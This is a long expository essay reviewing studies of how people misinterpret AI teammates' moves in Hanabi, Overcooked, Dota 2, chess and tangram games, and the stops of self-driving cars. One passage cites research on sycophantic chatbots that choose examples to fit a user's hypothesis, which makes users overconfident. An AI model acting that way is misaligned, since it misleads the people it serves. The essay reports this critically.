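Unlike the agents above, language models have read about Hanabi, and possibly about human conventions for it, but have not necessarily practiced it with copies of themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced humans. The models included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were old by late 2026, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

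When two different models played together, their score was between what the weaker and the stronger model each scored with copies of itself. This suggests that the models rely less on private codes than self-play agents do. But they may share a code because they learned from similar material, and these tests included no human partners.

Some of the models' habits would be easy to misread. In one setup, the model o4-mini discarded only when the team had run out of hint tokens. It discarded more often when the prompt included strategic advice and a list of what each card could still be. A human who saw only the game might think the model had a plan for managing tokens, and could not know that its approach depended on the prompt.

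The language models also gave redundant hints when the researchers didn't tell them what their partners already knew. A human is likely to find such a hint especially meaningful. By Grice's reasoning, a cooperative partner wouldn't spend a token to repeat that a card is red unless the hint had another purpose, such as "play it now". Intentional's designers prevented it from repeating hints. The language models repeated them because they lacked information about what their partners knew.

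Unlike most Hanabi agents, a language model can write down a reason for its move. In one of the setups, Ramesh and colleagues had the models record their reasons and their beliefs about what other players knew, and then gave them these notes on the next turn. A human partner who could read the notes would have more information than the hint alone. But a written reason can be plausible without having produced the move, so the human might only replace one mistaken explanation of the move with another.

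### What players' ratings leave out

Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues (2024) use Hanabi in *More than Task Performance* to argue that scores aren't enough to evaluate an AI teammate. The experiments with SmartBot and Other-Play support this. The usual alternative is to ask players whether they understood the agent, but this has a serious weakness, because a player who agrees with "I understand the agent's intentions" may have a convincing but false explanation.

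Scores can't show whether a player has correctly interpreted a hint either. If you take an arbitrary hint as an instruction and the card happens to be playable, the team gains a point and you feel that you understood your partner, so your mistake counts as a success in both the score and the survey. If you correctly recognize that a hint means nothing, you may report that you don't understand the agent's intentions, which counts as a failure in the survey.

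People may feel that an artificial partner understands them without feeling that they understand it better. In the self-estimation experiment in *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, twelve men who were new to Hanabi played with an agent that guessed its own cards from their moves and with one that did not. In games where the guesses mostly succeeded, players felt more strongly that the agent considered their actions and behaved as they intended, but they did not report being significantly more aware of its intentions. The sample was small, and the researchers had selected the successful games for this comparison.

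In the first thinking-time experiment, the same researchers gave players eight possible actions and asked them to arrange as many as they liked into a flowchart of the agent's strategy. The researchers had written the agent's rules, so they could have checked whether players' beliefs were correct by comparing each flowchart with those rules. They reported only how many actions players included, as a sign of how complex the strategy seemed, and this number did not differ between the two versions of the agent.

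## What do people read into movement in Overcooked, team games and traffic?

Under the rules of Hanabi, a hint is a message, even when the agent giving it has nothing to communicate. Overcooked has no such action, so players have to rely on a cook's position, its pauses, and what it picks up and puts down. People get plenty of practice at reading such cues in traffic. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how road users combine gaps, speed, position, indicators and stops to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency.

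Suppose the agent puts an onion on the counter between the two cooks. The human may take this as an offer ("use this one"), a request ("please cook this") or part of a plan to stockpile onions, but the agent may only have emptied its hands to pick up a dish. If the human misjudges the reason, they learn only where the onion is, because putting it down has no literal meaning. A Hanabi player who misjudges a partner's hint still learns that the card is red.

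### The early Overcooked experiments

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the simplified kitchen that later researchers adopted. They tested three kinds of agent with 60 people and measured only the score. They also described how people and agents moved around each other, but labeled these remarks speculation.

In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. When a human filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for the human to deliver soup from the top pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually relied on everyone going around in one direction during a given part of the task. They kept colliding with people who came the other way until the person yielded. Even Carroll and colleagues, who trained these agents, call them "headstrong", which describes a one-way habit as a character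 trait.

Lauffer and colleagues measured how much such a habit can lower the score in a simulation without humans. Their self-play agent had learned to play as if both cooks would circle a small kitchen clockwise, and it scored 240 with a copy of itself. They then trained a partner to expose the agent's weaknesses while still playing in a way that would suit some other partner. This partner circled counterclockwise, and the score fell to 4.6 because each cook acted as if the other would move out of the way. A person playing with the clockwise agent might wrongly think it was insisting on going first or politely waiting for them to pass.

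In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse and colleagues, 2021), 114 participants each played 20 one-minute rounds with various agents, compared partners after every second round, and commented freely at the end. One player said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", but others stood stuck unless the player made room. The same player thought that a partner would sometimes choose a role, such as filling the pot, and leave the other jobs to the player.

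That second impression may have been wrong about some of the partners. Only the best agent, which had trained with partners of different skill levels, used both pots about equally, while the others strongly preferred one. A player who sees a cook return to the same pot may think it chose that job to fit in with them, when it would have done the same with anyone. The mistake is hard to notice because the player can still use the idea of a role to predict where the cook will go next.

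Strouse and colleagues also found that people rarely moved, unlike the partners that self-play agents train with. Someone who pauses to see what the agent will do may therefore create a situation that did not occur in its training.

### An agent that stands still

In a hypothetical game of Overcooked, you are standing between the agent's cook and a pot, wondering whether to fetch a dish. The cook approaches with an onion and stops. Its partner in training would have been moving by now, so the agent has not learned what to do here, and "stay" happens to be its most probable action. Nothing in the kitchen changes, so it stays again on the next step. You think the cook is waiting for you to clear the way, so you step aside.

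Your move changes the agent's input. If the kitchen now resembles one from its training, the agent may walk to the pot and drop in the onion, which seems to confirm that it was waiting for you. If the kitchen is still unfamiliar, the agent may stay where it is, and you have given up your place without any benefit.

Even the first outcome is weak evidence. Say you were 80% sure that the cook was waiting. Once you move, a waiting cook goes to the pot 90% of the time and a frozen one 50% of the time (these figures are invented). If the cook goes, your confidence should rise only to 88%:

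(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.88

If the cook stays still, your confidence that it was waiting should fall to 44%. You would be right about the waiting only if the cook had stopped because you were in its way and would set off whenever the path was clear. A frozen cook may set off after any change that makes the scene familiar, even one unrelated to the path.

A cook can also stand still because it keeps trying to step onto an occupied tile. Carroll and colleagues saw this in programs they had trained to imitate people, which sometimes kept walking into each other. They added a rule that made a stuck program take a random action. A player who met one of these programs in a corridor could easily mistake its random step aside for courtesy.

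*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated partner that earned a hidden reward for staying on the same tile. A person paired with it would probably assume that it was waiting for something in the kitchen, not that it had been rewarded for standing still.

### What players write about their partners

Wang and colleagues also collected 144 written comments that show how people talk about such behavior. Each of 36 participants played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen, without knowing which agent was which. One agent, CooT, used a record of up to five earlier rounds to predict what a good partner for this player would do. MEP and HSP had trained with varied populations of partners, and BC imitated recorded play.

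Players gave very different accounts of cooks that paused or got in the way:

| What the cook did | A player's description | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waited for an onion | "it waits for me. Smart!" | CooT |
| Stopped after the player took its soup | "he would freak out" | CooT |
| Hesitated | "less confident" | HSP |
| Took a long time | "thinking about every step I do" | MEP |
| Blocked the way | "he loves me and likes to block in my way" | MEP |
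| Blocked the way | "Always wanted to achieve its purpose no matter what" | CooT |

The players may not have believed what they wrote. The remark about love is surely a joke, and the player who wrote "less confident" put the words in quotation marks. Another player said that CooT would "sometimes provide hints to me", which is the clearest case of someone reading movement as communication. But the player didn't say which movements seemed like hints, so we can't check whether those movements carried any information.

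One participant's comments do allow a partial check. This player liked to put onions on the middle counter and thought three of the four agents had discovered the habit, CooT at the beginning and HSP and BC in the last round. CooT could have learned it from earlier rounds, which were part of its input, but BC had no record of those rounds. BC's cook may have stood near the pot because the play it imitated included partners who passed onions across the counter. If so, the cook was there for the onion, as the player believed, but hadn't learned anything about the player.

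Other players had similar impressions. Wang and colleagues describe BC, MEP and HSP as non-adaptive, yet they counted 12 comments that mentioned these agents adapting, compared with nine for CooT. A language model sorted the comments and a researcher checked the results. Not all 12 comments are mistaken. One says that HSP's adaptation over time "is not obvious", and MEP and HSP have a memory that lets them respond to what has happened during play. But the player who wrote that BC "acts stupid at first but learns very fast" was mistaken, because BC was not learning.

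Players also disagreed about whether the same agent, MEP, got better or worse over the rounds. The players were gaining experience, and an agent with a fixed policy will behave differently when its partner does.

People don't find a message or a plan in everything an agent does. Three players commented that CooT would not add onions to a pot that already held some, but none of them took this as a signal. One player called some of the behavior of both CooT and BC "meaningless", and another wrote that HSP would "spin around for no reason".

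Wang and colleagues recorded the games but analyzed players' comments only for mentions of adaptation and negative behavior. They did not ask players what they thought a particular move meant, so we usually can't compare a player's interpretation with what the agent was doing at the time.

Most other evidence from Overcooked, including the most recent, consists of scores and ratings. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 participants rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way". *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) logged players' movements and collisions, but asked only how well the player and the AI had coordinated as a team. A player who reports that the agent got in the way may think it was stubborn, stuck or trying to tell them something, and the rating doesn't show which.

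Interviews could separate these beliefs, but researchers seldom use them for this purpose. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) included interviews after a chess task in which a person and an AI shared the choice of each move. One participant started restricting the AI's options because of an early move that "lost me my knight". Another found its behavior "either reasonable or really, really stupid". The interviews were meant to explain why people changed roles, and both remarks are about the AI's ability rather than what the players thought it was trying to do.

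### An onion on the counter

Researchers can also study offers without asking anyone about them. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of actions in which one cook's action makes the other's possible. They call the enabling action a trigger. For example, putting an onion on the counter allows the partner to pick it up.

The main study had 31 participants, four agents and two kitchens. In one kitchen, a counter separated the cooks, so they had to pass things across it to make any soup. In the other, each cook could work alone, but passing onions over the central counter saved a long walk.

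The agents left 37% to 41% of the humans' triggers unanswered in the divided kitchen and, depending on the agent, 70% to 98% in the open kitchen. They could earn the reward in the open kitchen without accepting onions, so training gave them little incentive to learn to accept them.

These figures measure responses to actions, whatever the player intended. Putting an onion down only to free one's hands still counts as a trigger, though an agent that leaves the onion there has not ignored an offer. The human faces the same ambiguity when the agent puts something down. In the divided kitchen, an onion on the shared counter is useful mainly to the partner, so reading it as an offer is usually safe. In the open kitchen, the agent may come back for the onion or have no further use for it.

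Even when one cook picked up what the other had put down, the exchange often achieved nothing. With human partners in the open kitchen, COLE, the agent with the highest average score there, averaged 1.9 exchanges that contributed to a finished soup without the item going back and forth, and 6.3 that failed to contribute or passed the item back and forth. Scores correlated strongly with useful exchanges in the divided kitchen (0.81) but only weakly in the open one (0.19). A player whose team scores well in an open kitchen therefore can't conclude that the agent understands what the onions on the counter are for.

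### A teammate's death in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight each other, and each player controls a character called a hero. OpenAI trained a team of agents called OpenAI Five through the equivalent of about 45,000 years of self-play. In 2019, it let people play on mixed teams with the agents. One player, known as Sheever, later said of an agent playing the hero Viper, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point." She imagined it thinking "I'm sure she knows what she's doing", and said it had believed in her.

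Sheever was partly joking, and OpenAI published her remark as a testimonial, not a finding. But researchers could have tested whether the death was a sacrifice. To call it one, we would need to know at least three things.

- **Her hero was in danger, and Viper's action helped.** A recording of the game could show this, together with simulations of what would have happened if Viper had stayed away.
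- **The agent acted because of that danger.** Researchers could restart the game from just before the fight many times, with her hero in danger in half the runs and safe in the others. If Viper joined the fight equally often in both, it was not there to save her.
- **The death was not a miscalculation.** An agent that expects to win a fight and loses has made a mistake. If Viper nearly always died after similar moves in training, and the agent kept making them when a teammate needed help, a mistake would be less likely.

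An agent could meet all three conditions without caring about Sheever. Training rewarded it for beating other teams, and losing one hero to save another can help a team win. Calling this a sacrifice would still help predict the agent's behavior, since it would probably do the same again.

Showing that Viper trusted Sheever would take separate evidence, though it was natural for her to feel that it did. OpenAI trained the agents only with copies of themselves, so Viper may have followed her into a bad fight because, in training, a teammate who started a fight usually had good reason to. Researchers could test this explanation by pairing the agent with strong and weak human players. If it followed both equally readily, its behavior would reflect a general habit rather than an opinion of Sheever.

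### Cars that stop

In traffic, people can get hurt if they misread a stop. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes research by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, who analyzed 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos. In one video, a family of four stands at the curb of a residential street with no crossing. A self-driving car slows down as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, the car starts moving again, and they jump back onto the sidewalk. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

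At first the family signaled for the car to go ahead. After it had stood beside them for 11 seconds, they apparently took the stop as yielding and stepped into the road. Nobody interviewed them, but that step showed what they believed at that moment more clearly than a later rating could have.

The stop was probably not arbitrary. Brown's explanation is that the car stops to avoid hitting pedestrians but doesn't understand their signals. If so, the family was right that the car had stopped because of them, but wrong to think it was offering to let them cross. We can't tell from the footage whether the car's behavior came from training or from a hand-written rule. We also can't tell how common such misunderstandings are, since enthusiasts chose what to film and upload.

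Brown has since filmed self-driving cars at four-way intersections in the United States. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, he explains that human drivers treat a slight movement or a small drop in speed as a sign of what another car will do. The self-driving cars stop at the intersection and wait a long time before moving. Sometimes they start at the same moment as another car and stop again. Brown says other drivers are left wondering, "Is it going or not?" A driver who takes the first small movement to mean that the car is going will be wrong whenever it stops again.

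His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who spent a long time riding and filming self-driving shuttle buses for her research, argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode". Stopping may be the safest behavior from a technical perspective, but people nearby still have to interpret it, and they may act on their interpretation before the vehicle moves again.

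## How does a misreading distort beliefs about the agent over repeated play?

In the earlier Hanabi example, you were 90% sure that your partner hinted on purpose, so you gave a touched card a 71% chance of being playable and played it. If the card fails, the team loses a life, but you learn something about your partner. A purposeful partner touches only 10% of unplayable cards and an arbitrary one touches 40%, so this outcome is four times as likely with an arbitrary partner. Dividing your original 9 to 1 odds in favor of a purposeful partner by four gives 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If a second touched card fails, the odds drop to about 0.56 to 1, or 36%.

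| Touched cards that failed | Partner hints on purpose | Next touched card is playable |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90% | 71% |
| 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 44% |

If a successful play gains as much as a failed one loses, the next touched card is still worth playing after one failure, but not after two. By then the team has one life left, so you can learn that your partner's hints are probably arbitrary only after making most of the mistakes the game permits.

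Luck can delay the discovery that a partner's hints are arbitrary. Each touched card that turns out to be playable doubles your odds that the hints are meaningful, so two successes cancel one failure. An arbitrary partner's touched cards are playable 30% of the time, and if the first one is, you become 95% sure that the partner's hints are meaningful.

Lives reset with each new game of Hanabi, so a player who keeps the same partner could go on learning. Few experiments allow this. In the 2017 experiment by Eger and colleagues, players got a randomly chosen agent each game, so what they learned about one could mislead them about the next. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used two Hanabi games per partner, which it describes as a limited form of repeated interaction. Overcooked experiments can be even shorter. Participants in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel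 Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) played one four-minute game with each agent, and those in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* played one round of 200 time steps with each type of agent.

Real players may also learn more slowly than they would by following Bayes' rule. In two learning experiments with 20 people each, *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* found that people tended to discard information suggesting they had made a mistake. A Hanabi player who blames a failed card on bad luck will keep their belief close to 90%.

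### When "arbitrary" is not on the list

Bayes' rule only moves belief between the explanations you consider. Suppose it never occurs to you that a hint could be arbitrary. You are 95% sure that your partner touches cards you should play, and you give a 5% chance to the opposite code, in which the partner touches 80% of unplayable cards and 10% of playable ones. A touched card that fails is eight times as likely under the opposite code. After two failures, you are 77% sure that a hint means "don't play this".

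You noticed that something was wrong, but you replaced one false rule with another. Once you trust the new rule enough to play the cards your partner doesn't touch, 70% of those will fail too, which pushes you back toward the old rule. You could swing between the two for many games.

A vague reading can last even longer. If you decide that a hint means "keep this card", you keep it. If the card becomes playable six turns later, the agent seems to have planned ahead, and if it doesn't, you can still expect it to become playable later.

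Some of the chess players in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* also explained bad moves by finding a new purpose for them. Each of 21 club players had an AI teammate, Maia, trained to predict human moves, including mistakes. On every turn, the player either named a type of piece for Maia to move or let Maia name the type and then chose the move. Maia always played at about the strength of an intermediate club player. The researchers told players only that their teammate was an AI.

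In interviews after the game, one player was convinced that Maia had deliberately played worse as the game went on. Another saw both strong and inexplicable moves and concluded that Maia could play well but sometimes chose not to. Maia's strength setting never changed, and its training gave it no reason to lose. Its bad moves probably imitated the mistakes of players at that strength. As in Dennett's observation about people, both players revised their view of what Maia wanted before they questioned whether its moves had a purpose.

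Others gave Maia credit for insight, as Kasparov supposedly did with Deep Blue. One player, puzzled by the piece Maia had named, thought "maybe there's some deeper reasoning I didn't think about". Another kept relying on Maia because it might have seen further ahead. They may have been right. The players' chess ratings ranged from 400 to 2200 and Maia's was 1500, so the weakest players had good reason to assume Maia saw more than they did, and the strongest had little. The interviews don't connect these remarks to particular moves, so we can't check whether the moves deserved the credit.

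The study covers a single session of four short practice positions and one full game, so it can't show how long such beliefs last. It does suggest that the result of a game affects them. Players who won rated their team's cohesion at 2.82 out of 6, against 1.94 for those who lost or drew. Winners also reported more trust, but the difference was not significant.

Telling players the truth would give them the explanation they were missing, though it may not be enough for everyone. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, some people formed false but coherent beliefs about which of their actions led to punishment. Many corrected their behavior once the researchers told them the real cause, but some did not.

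### When the player stops acting on hints

After two failures, it is sensible to stop playing touched cards. But you learn nothing about your partner from a card that stays in your hand. If you discard it, you see what it was and can work out whether it was playable when your partner touched it. Discarding gives you this evidence without losing a life, though a player who has stopped caring about hints is unlikely to keep track.

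This makes some errors last longer than others. A player who overrates an arbitrary partner keeps playing the cards it touches and learns from the failures, but a player who underrates a purposeful partner stops playing those cards and never sees the successes that would correct the mistake. Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. In the example, a player who permanently gives up on every partner whose first two touched cards fail is wrong about the 36% that hint on purpose.

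*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect doesn't require people to give up completely. In its example, a learner tries an option twice, with payoffs that have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above 0, the learner tries the option ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The learner then averages all the payoffs. The expected average is −0.14, and about 59% of such learners end up below 0, because ten new payoffs dilute a good first impression more than one new payoff dilutes a bad one.

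Denrell proves that learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly are not too pessimistic on average, but that more than half still end up with too low an estimate when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed.

If Other-Play's hints in the 2021 Hanabi experiment followed a learnable code, the players who gave up on the agent and ignored its hints lost any chance of learning it. The chess player who began restricting Maia's options after losing a knight was defending sensibly, but as a result saw less of how Maia chose pieces.

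### When the player's response confirms the reading

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a self-confirming equilibrium as a stable situation in which each player's strategy is the best response to what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about situations that never come up, because the players' own play never tests them.

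Suppose you are playing Overcooked with an agent that only ever uses the top pot, like the ones Carroll and colleagues trained. You think it has chosen the top pot and left the bottom one to you, so you use the bottom pot. Every round goes as you expect, so you have no reason to test your false belief that the agent would switch if you took the top pot. The mistake does no harm until you are busy elsewhere and count on the agent to fill the bottom pot.

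In other cases, the player's response changes what the agent does. One example is the earlier cook that freezes in front of you and starts moving when you step aside. With the earlier figures, seeing this once should raise your confidence that it was waiting for you from 80% to 88%. If it happens five times and you treat each time as new evidence, you reach 99%. But if the agent always takes its most probable action and the kitchen looks the same each time, the last four times were bound to turn out like the first, so they add no evidence and your confidence should still be 88%.

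*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in conversation. When a chatbot picks examples to fit a user's hypothesis and the user treats them as fresh evidence, the user grows more confident, although the examples contain no new information about the world. A player who always steps aside selects the evidence in much the same way, but through their own actions rather than the agent's.

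*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) shows part of this process in an experiment that measured participants' beliefs. In each of five rounds, 201 people chose between taking box B alone and taking both boxes, A and B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted both. The "AI" in fact predicted "one box" every round for some participants and "both" every round for others. Participants learned the prediction after each round.

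Overall, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed. The improvement came from people for whom the AI always predicted "both". Box B was always empty for them, so they sensibly took both boxes more often over time. An onlooker who saw only the rising accuracy might conclude that the AI was learning to predict people's choices.

The participants did not draw that conclusion. Their average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6% throughout. The experiment shows that people can make an arbitrary prediction come true by adapting to it, but not that this strengthens their belief in the predictor. Five rounds may be too few for their belief to grow, or people may partly notice that they are helping to make the predictions come true.

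### Overrating and underrating the same agent

People who only watch an agent can't influence it, but they still make errors in both directions. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of reinforcement-learning agents at successive stages of training. In interviews with nine viewers, some inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Another viewer saw a system in its path: "1 down, one right, then 2 down one right, then three down". The researchers suggest that viewers may have overestimated how deliberate the agent's strategy was. The study encouraged this to some extent, because the interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain" and the figure on the screen looked human.

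A larger study used a cleaning robot and a robot arm instead, and collected 816 answers from 34 people. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) re-examined these answers in *Grounding Insight* and found the opposite error. Viewers often mistook exploration for aimlessness or a failure to learn, and overlooked gradual improvement. One viewer wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all".

An exploring agent is partly random, but it does learn from its random actions. On the whole, viewers were better at judging progress than at explaining it. Their ratings of how much each robot had learned rose during training and roughly followed the robots' actual progress.

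### Fifty rounds with GPT-5

If a partner's messages have a pattern, more practice should help people learn it. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested this with a game that uses tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One player describes a marked figure, and the other tries to pick it out of a grid of ten. After each round, the players see whether the choice was right and swap roles. Each figure comes up five times over 50 rounds.

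The researchers kept data from 109 people, who played with either another person or GPT-5 without being told which. They also paired GPT-5 with a copy of itself.

| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

Pairs of people and pairs of GPT-5 copies both developed conventions. The GPT-5 pairs started out almost as badly as the mixed pairs, so they must have developed much of their shared language during the game. But people mostly compared the figures to things, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 mostly described the figures' geometry. People often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not adopt.

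In every other combination, players reused more of a description's words if it had worked the last time, but when GPT-5 described figures to a person, success made no significant difference. Someone used to human partners could therefore wrongly take a new description from GPT-5 as a sign that the old one had failed.

A second experiment, with 142 people, included a version of GPT-5 instructed to use comparisons and keep its descriptions short. Its messages became as short as people's, and it reused successful descriptions more than the standard version did. Accuracy also improved over the standard version but remained well below that of human pairs. Yet 59% of its partners thought it was human, compared with 12% for the standard version and 84% for actual people. Many players therefore held a false belief about what their partner was after 50 rounds of feedback.

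This is good evidence that repeated play does not by itself produce a shared code, even when both partners can form one with their own kind. It is much weaker evidence about misattribution. GPT-5's descriptions were not arbitrary, and a person who picked the wrong figure misunderstood a description but did not necessarily see a purpose that wasn't there. The exit survey covered how helpful and adaptable the partner was, but not what players had taken any message to mean. The experiments also used GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, and newer models may adapt to people better.

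### What a corrected mental model would be

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI model's behavior felt they understood it but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. Researchers could stop the game and ask players what the agent will do next, rather than asking whether they understand it.

Researchers already use such tests outside shared games. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's behavior, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The change in their accuracy shows whether the explanation improved their model of the agent, regardless of how convincing they found it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked people to guess a language model's answer to a question and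 rate their confidence. The instructions stressed that they should guess what the model would say, even if they thought it was wrong. Hanabi players would need the same instruction, because someone who names the best hint in each position will often predict a good agent's hint correctly without knowing anything particular about that agent.

Letting people investigate the agent themselves helps some of them. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants formed hypotheses about an agent and used a tool to look for relevant behavior. Some adjusted their confidence when the evidence didn't fit, but confirmation bias made others overconfident. One of the chess players devised a test without a tool. When one of their pieces was under attack, they let Maia name the piece to move, to see whether it would move the threatened one to safety.

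A player with a corrected model can predict the moves of an agent that follows a code, but nobody can reliably predict the next hint from an agent that hints arbitrarily, and a player with a correct model would know that. The test should therefore ask for probabilities. In the running example, a player who understood the arbitrary partner would say that it touches any given card 40% of the time, whether or not the card is playable.

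The test must also include situations the player has been avoiding. The Overcooked player who always uses the bottom pot would correctly predict the agent's next move in every ordinary round. Only a question about what the agent would do if the player took the top pot would reveal the mistake.

How often people's plays succeed is weaker evidence of what they believe about an agent than asking them. Fukushima and colleagues analyzed 86,968 Hanabi plays and compared the success rate with the rate predicted from the hints' literal content. People beat that prediction by 26.2 percentage points with human partners and 16.4 with AI partners. The margin was larger with Intentional and Full, which hint to get the human to act, than with Outer, which often doesn't, even when the same person played with different agents. People may have learned which agents to trust, but someone who played every touched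 card without forming a view of the partner would also do better with Intentional, because its hints point to playable cards more often.

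## Why are the resulting failures hard to diagnose, and how can a signal be told from an accident?

Success rates summarize thousands of plays, but a player or developer usually starts with one play that went wrong. Suppose that in Hanabi the green stack has reached 3 and the red stack 1. You have just pointed out the agent's only blue card, a 1 that the blue stack needs. Instead of playing it, the agent tells you that your oldest card is your only 4. You play that card, hoping it is the green 4, but it is the red 4. The team loses a life, and because the other red 4 is already in the discard pile, the red stack can never pass 3.

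At least five explanations fit this turn:

| Explanation | What happened | What you should do next time |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | The agent would have named 4 whatever the color of the card | Rely only on the literal content of its hints |
| Another code | In the agent's training, this hint meant something else, such as "discard your newest card" | Learn the code |
| A misread hint | The hint was a warning to keep the card, and most experienced players would have seen that | Check the discard pile first |
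| An ignored hint | The agent did not respond to your blue hint, and you assumed it had passed up a sure point for something urgent | Stop inferring urgency from what it leaves undone |
| Bad play | The hint really was an instruction to play the card, and it was a mistake | Keep following such hints, but expect some errors |

More than one of these explanations can be true. An agent that did not respond to the blue hint may also have named 4 for no reason. It matters which ones are true, because the remedies conflict. If the agent was warning you and you start ignoring its hints, you will probably discard the next card it warns you about.

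### What scores, logs and players leave out

The score doesn't distinguish between the five explanations, because the team loses the same life and card under all of them. An average over many games can show that two partners play badly together, but not which of their habits is responsible.

A log contains every card, hint and play, but several explanations can fit it in hindsight. The red 4 in the discard pile makes the hint look like a warning not to discard the card, while the green stack at 3 makes it look like an instruction to play it. The log doesn't show what the agent would have done if your card had been different.

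Analyzing many logs together can partly make up for this. In the comparison by Fukushima and colleagues, 38% to 41% of people's plays would be expected to fail with each of the three agents from the 2017 experiment, based on the hints' literal content. The actual failure rate was 34.4% with Outer and 14.4% with one of the two agents that hint on purpose.

But this comparison can't show whether those people misread anything. Fukushima and colleagues prove that if the deck is fairly shuffled and the player uses only the game record, a lasting difference between predicted and actual failures means the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content. They stress that neither a positive nor a negative difference shows that the player misread a signal or shared a convention with the partner. A difference of zero is also ambiguous, because a player who plays only cards that are certain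 to succeed will produce exactly zero, however much the partner's hints convey.

Players can say how they understood a hint, which isn't in any log. But you would probably describe the failed turn as "it told me to play a card that wasn't playable", whichever of the five explanations was correct. The button for marking questionable moves wouldn't help either, because the hint looked good until you turned the card over.

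### When the result comes late

The red 4 fails immediately, but other mistakes take longer to show. If an arbitrary hint persuades you to keep a worthless card, you may discard a useful one in its place, and nobody notices until a stack gets stuck near the end of the game. By then you have seen many other hints that could have misled you.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people correct themselves in such a situation. Each of 26 players played six games of a naval battle, commanding five aircraft. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, they decided how many aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. Two agents trained by reinforcement learning advised them, with DefenseAI recommending a number of defenders and OffenseAI a number of attackers. Players could follow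 or overrule either one.

Defense timing mattered most. Players tended to score best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, whereas DefenseAI favored sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. Attack timing had a smaller effect. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they didn't change their defense. After a good game, they mostly kept their timing (p = 0.002 for the difference). Players also became more cautious overall after heavy losses, which tended to move them away from the defense that worked best.

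Parakh and Feigh conclude that people blamed the wrong decision and the wrong advisor. The claim about the decision is better supported than the claim about the advisor. The researchers inferred blame from what players changed. They also asked players after each game when each advisor's suggestions might have hurt them, but did not analyze the answers. Delaying the attack keeps aircraft in reserve, as they point out, so a player who delayed it may have correctly blamed the defense but chosen a weak remedy.

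Two other features of the experiment make the errors harder to judge. The "best" defense is the one that scored best in these games, and nobody has proved it optimal. Difficulty also varied between games, and hard games tended to end in low scores, so some players may have lost without making a mistake worth correcting.

Hanabi players face a similar problem even with only one partner, because they have to divide the blame for a loss among dozens of hints and their own readings of them. If they behave like the naval commanders, they will change something after losing, but it may not be what caused the loss.

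### Going back to the turn

Unlike the player, a researcher with a saved copy of the game can return to the moment before the agent named 4 and let it choose again. The copy has to include the agent's memory, if it has one. If the agent always takes its most probable action, it will name 4 every time, which shows only that it is consistent. If it chooses at random according to its action probabilities, it might name 4 in 30 of 100 reruns. This would show that it had no strong preference for 4, but the probability of naming 4 could still depend on the player's card.

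To find out whether they do, the researcher can change the card. Swapping the red 4 for another 4 works well, because the hint "4" then points to the same place and has the same literal content. Two swaps are especially informative:

- **A green 4**, which is playable.
- **A blue 4**, which is not playable, but whose other copy is still in the deck.

If the agent names 4 equally often for all three cards, the hint carries no information about whether to play or keep your card. If it names 4 mainly for the red card, the hint works as a warning. If it names 4 mainly for the green card, the hint is normally an instruction to play, and the original turn looks like an error.

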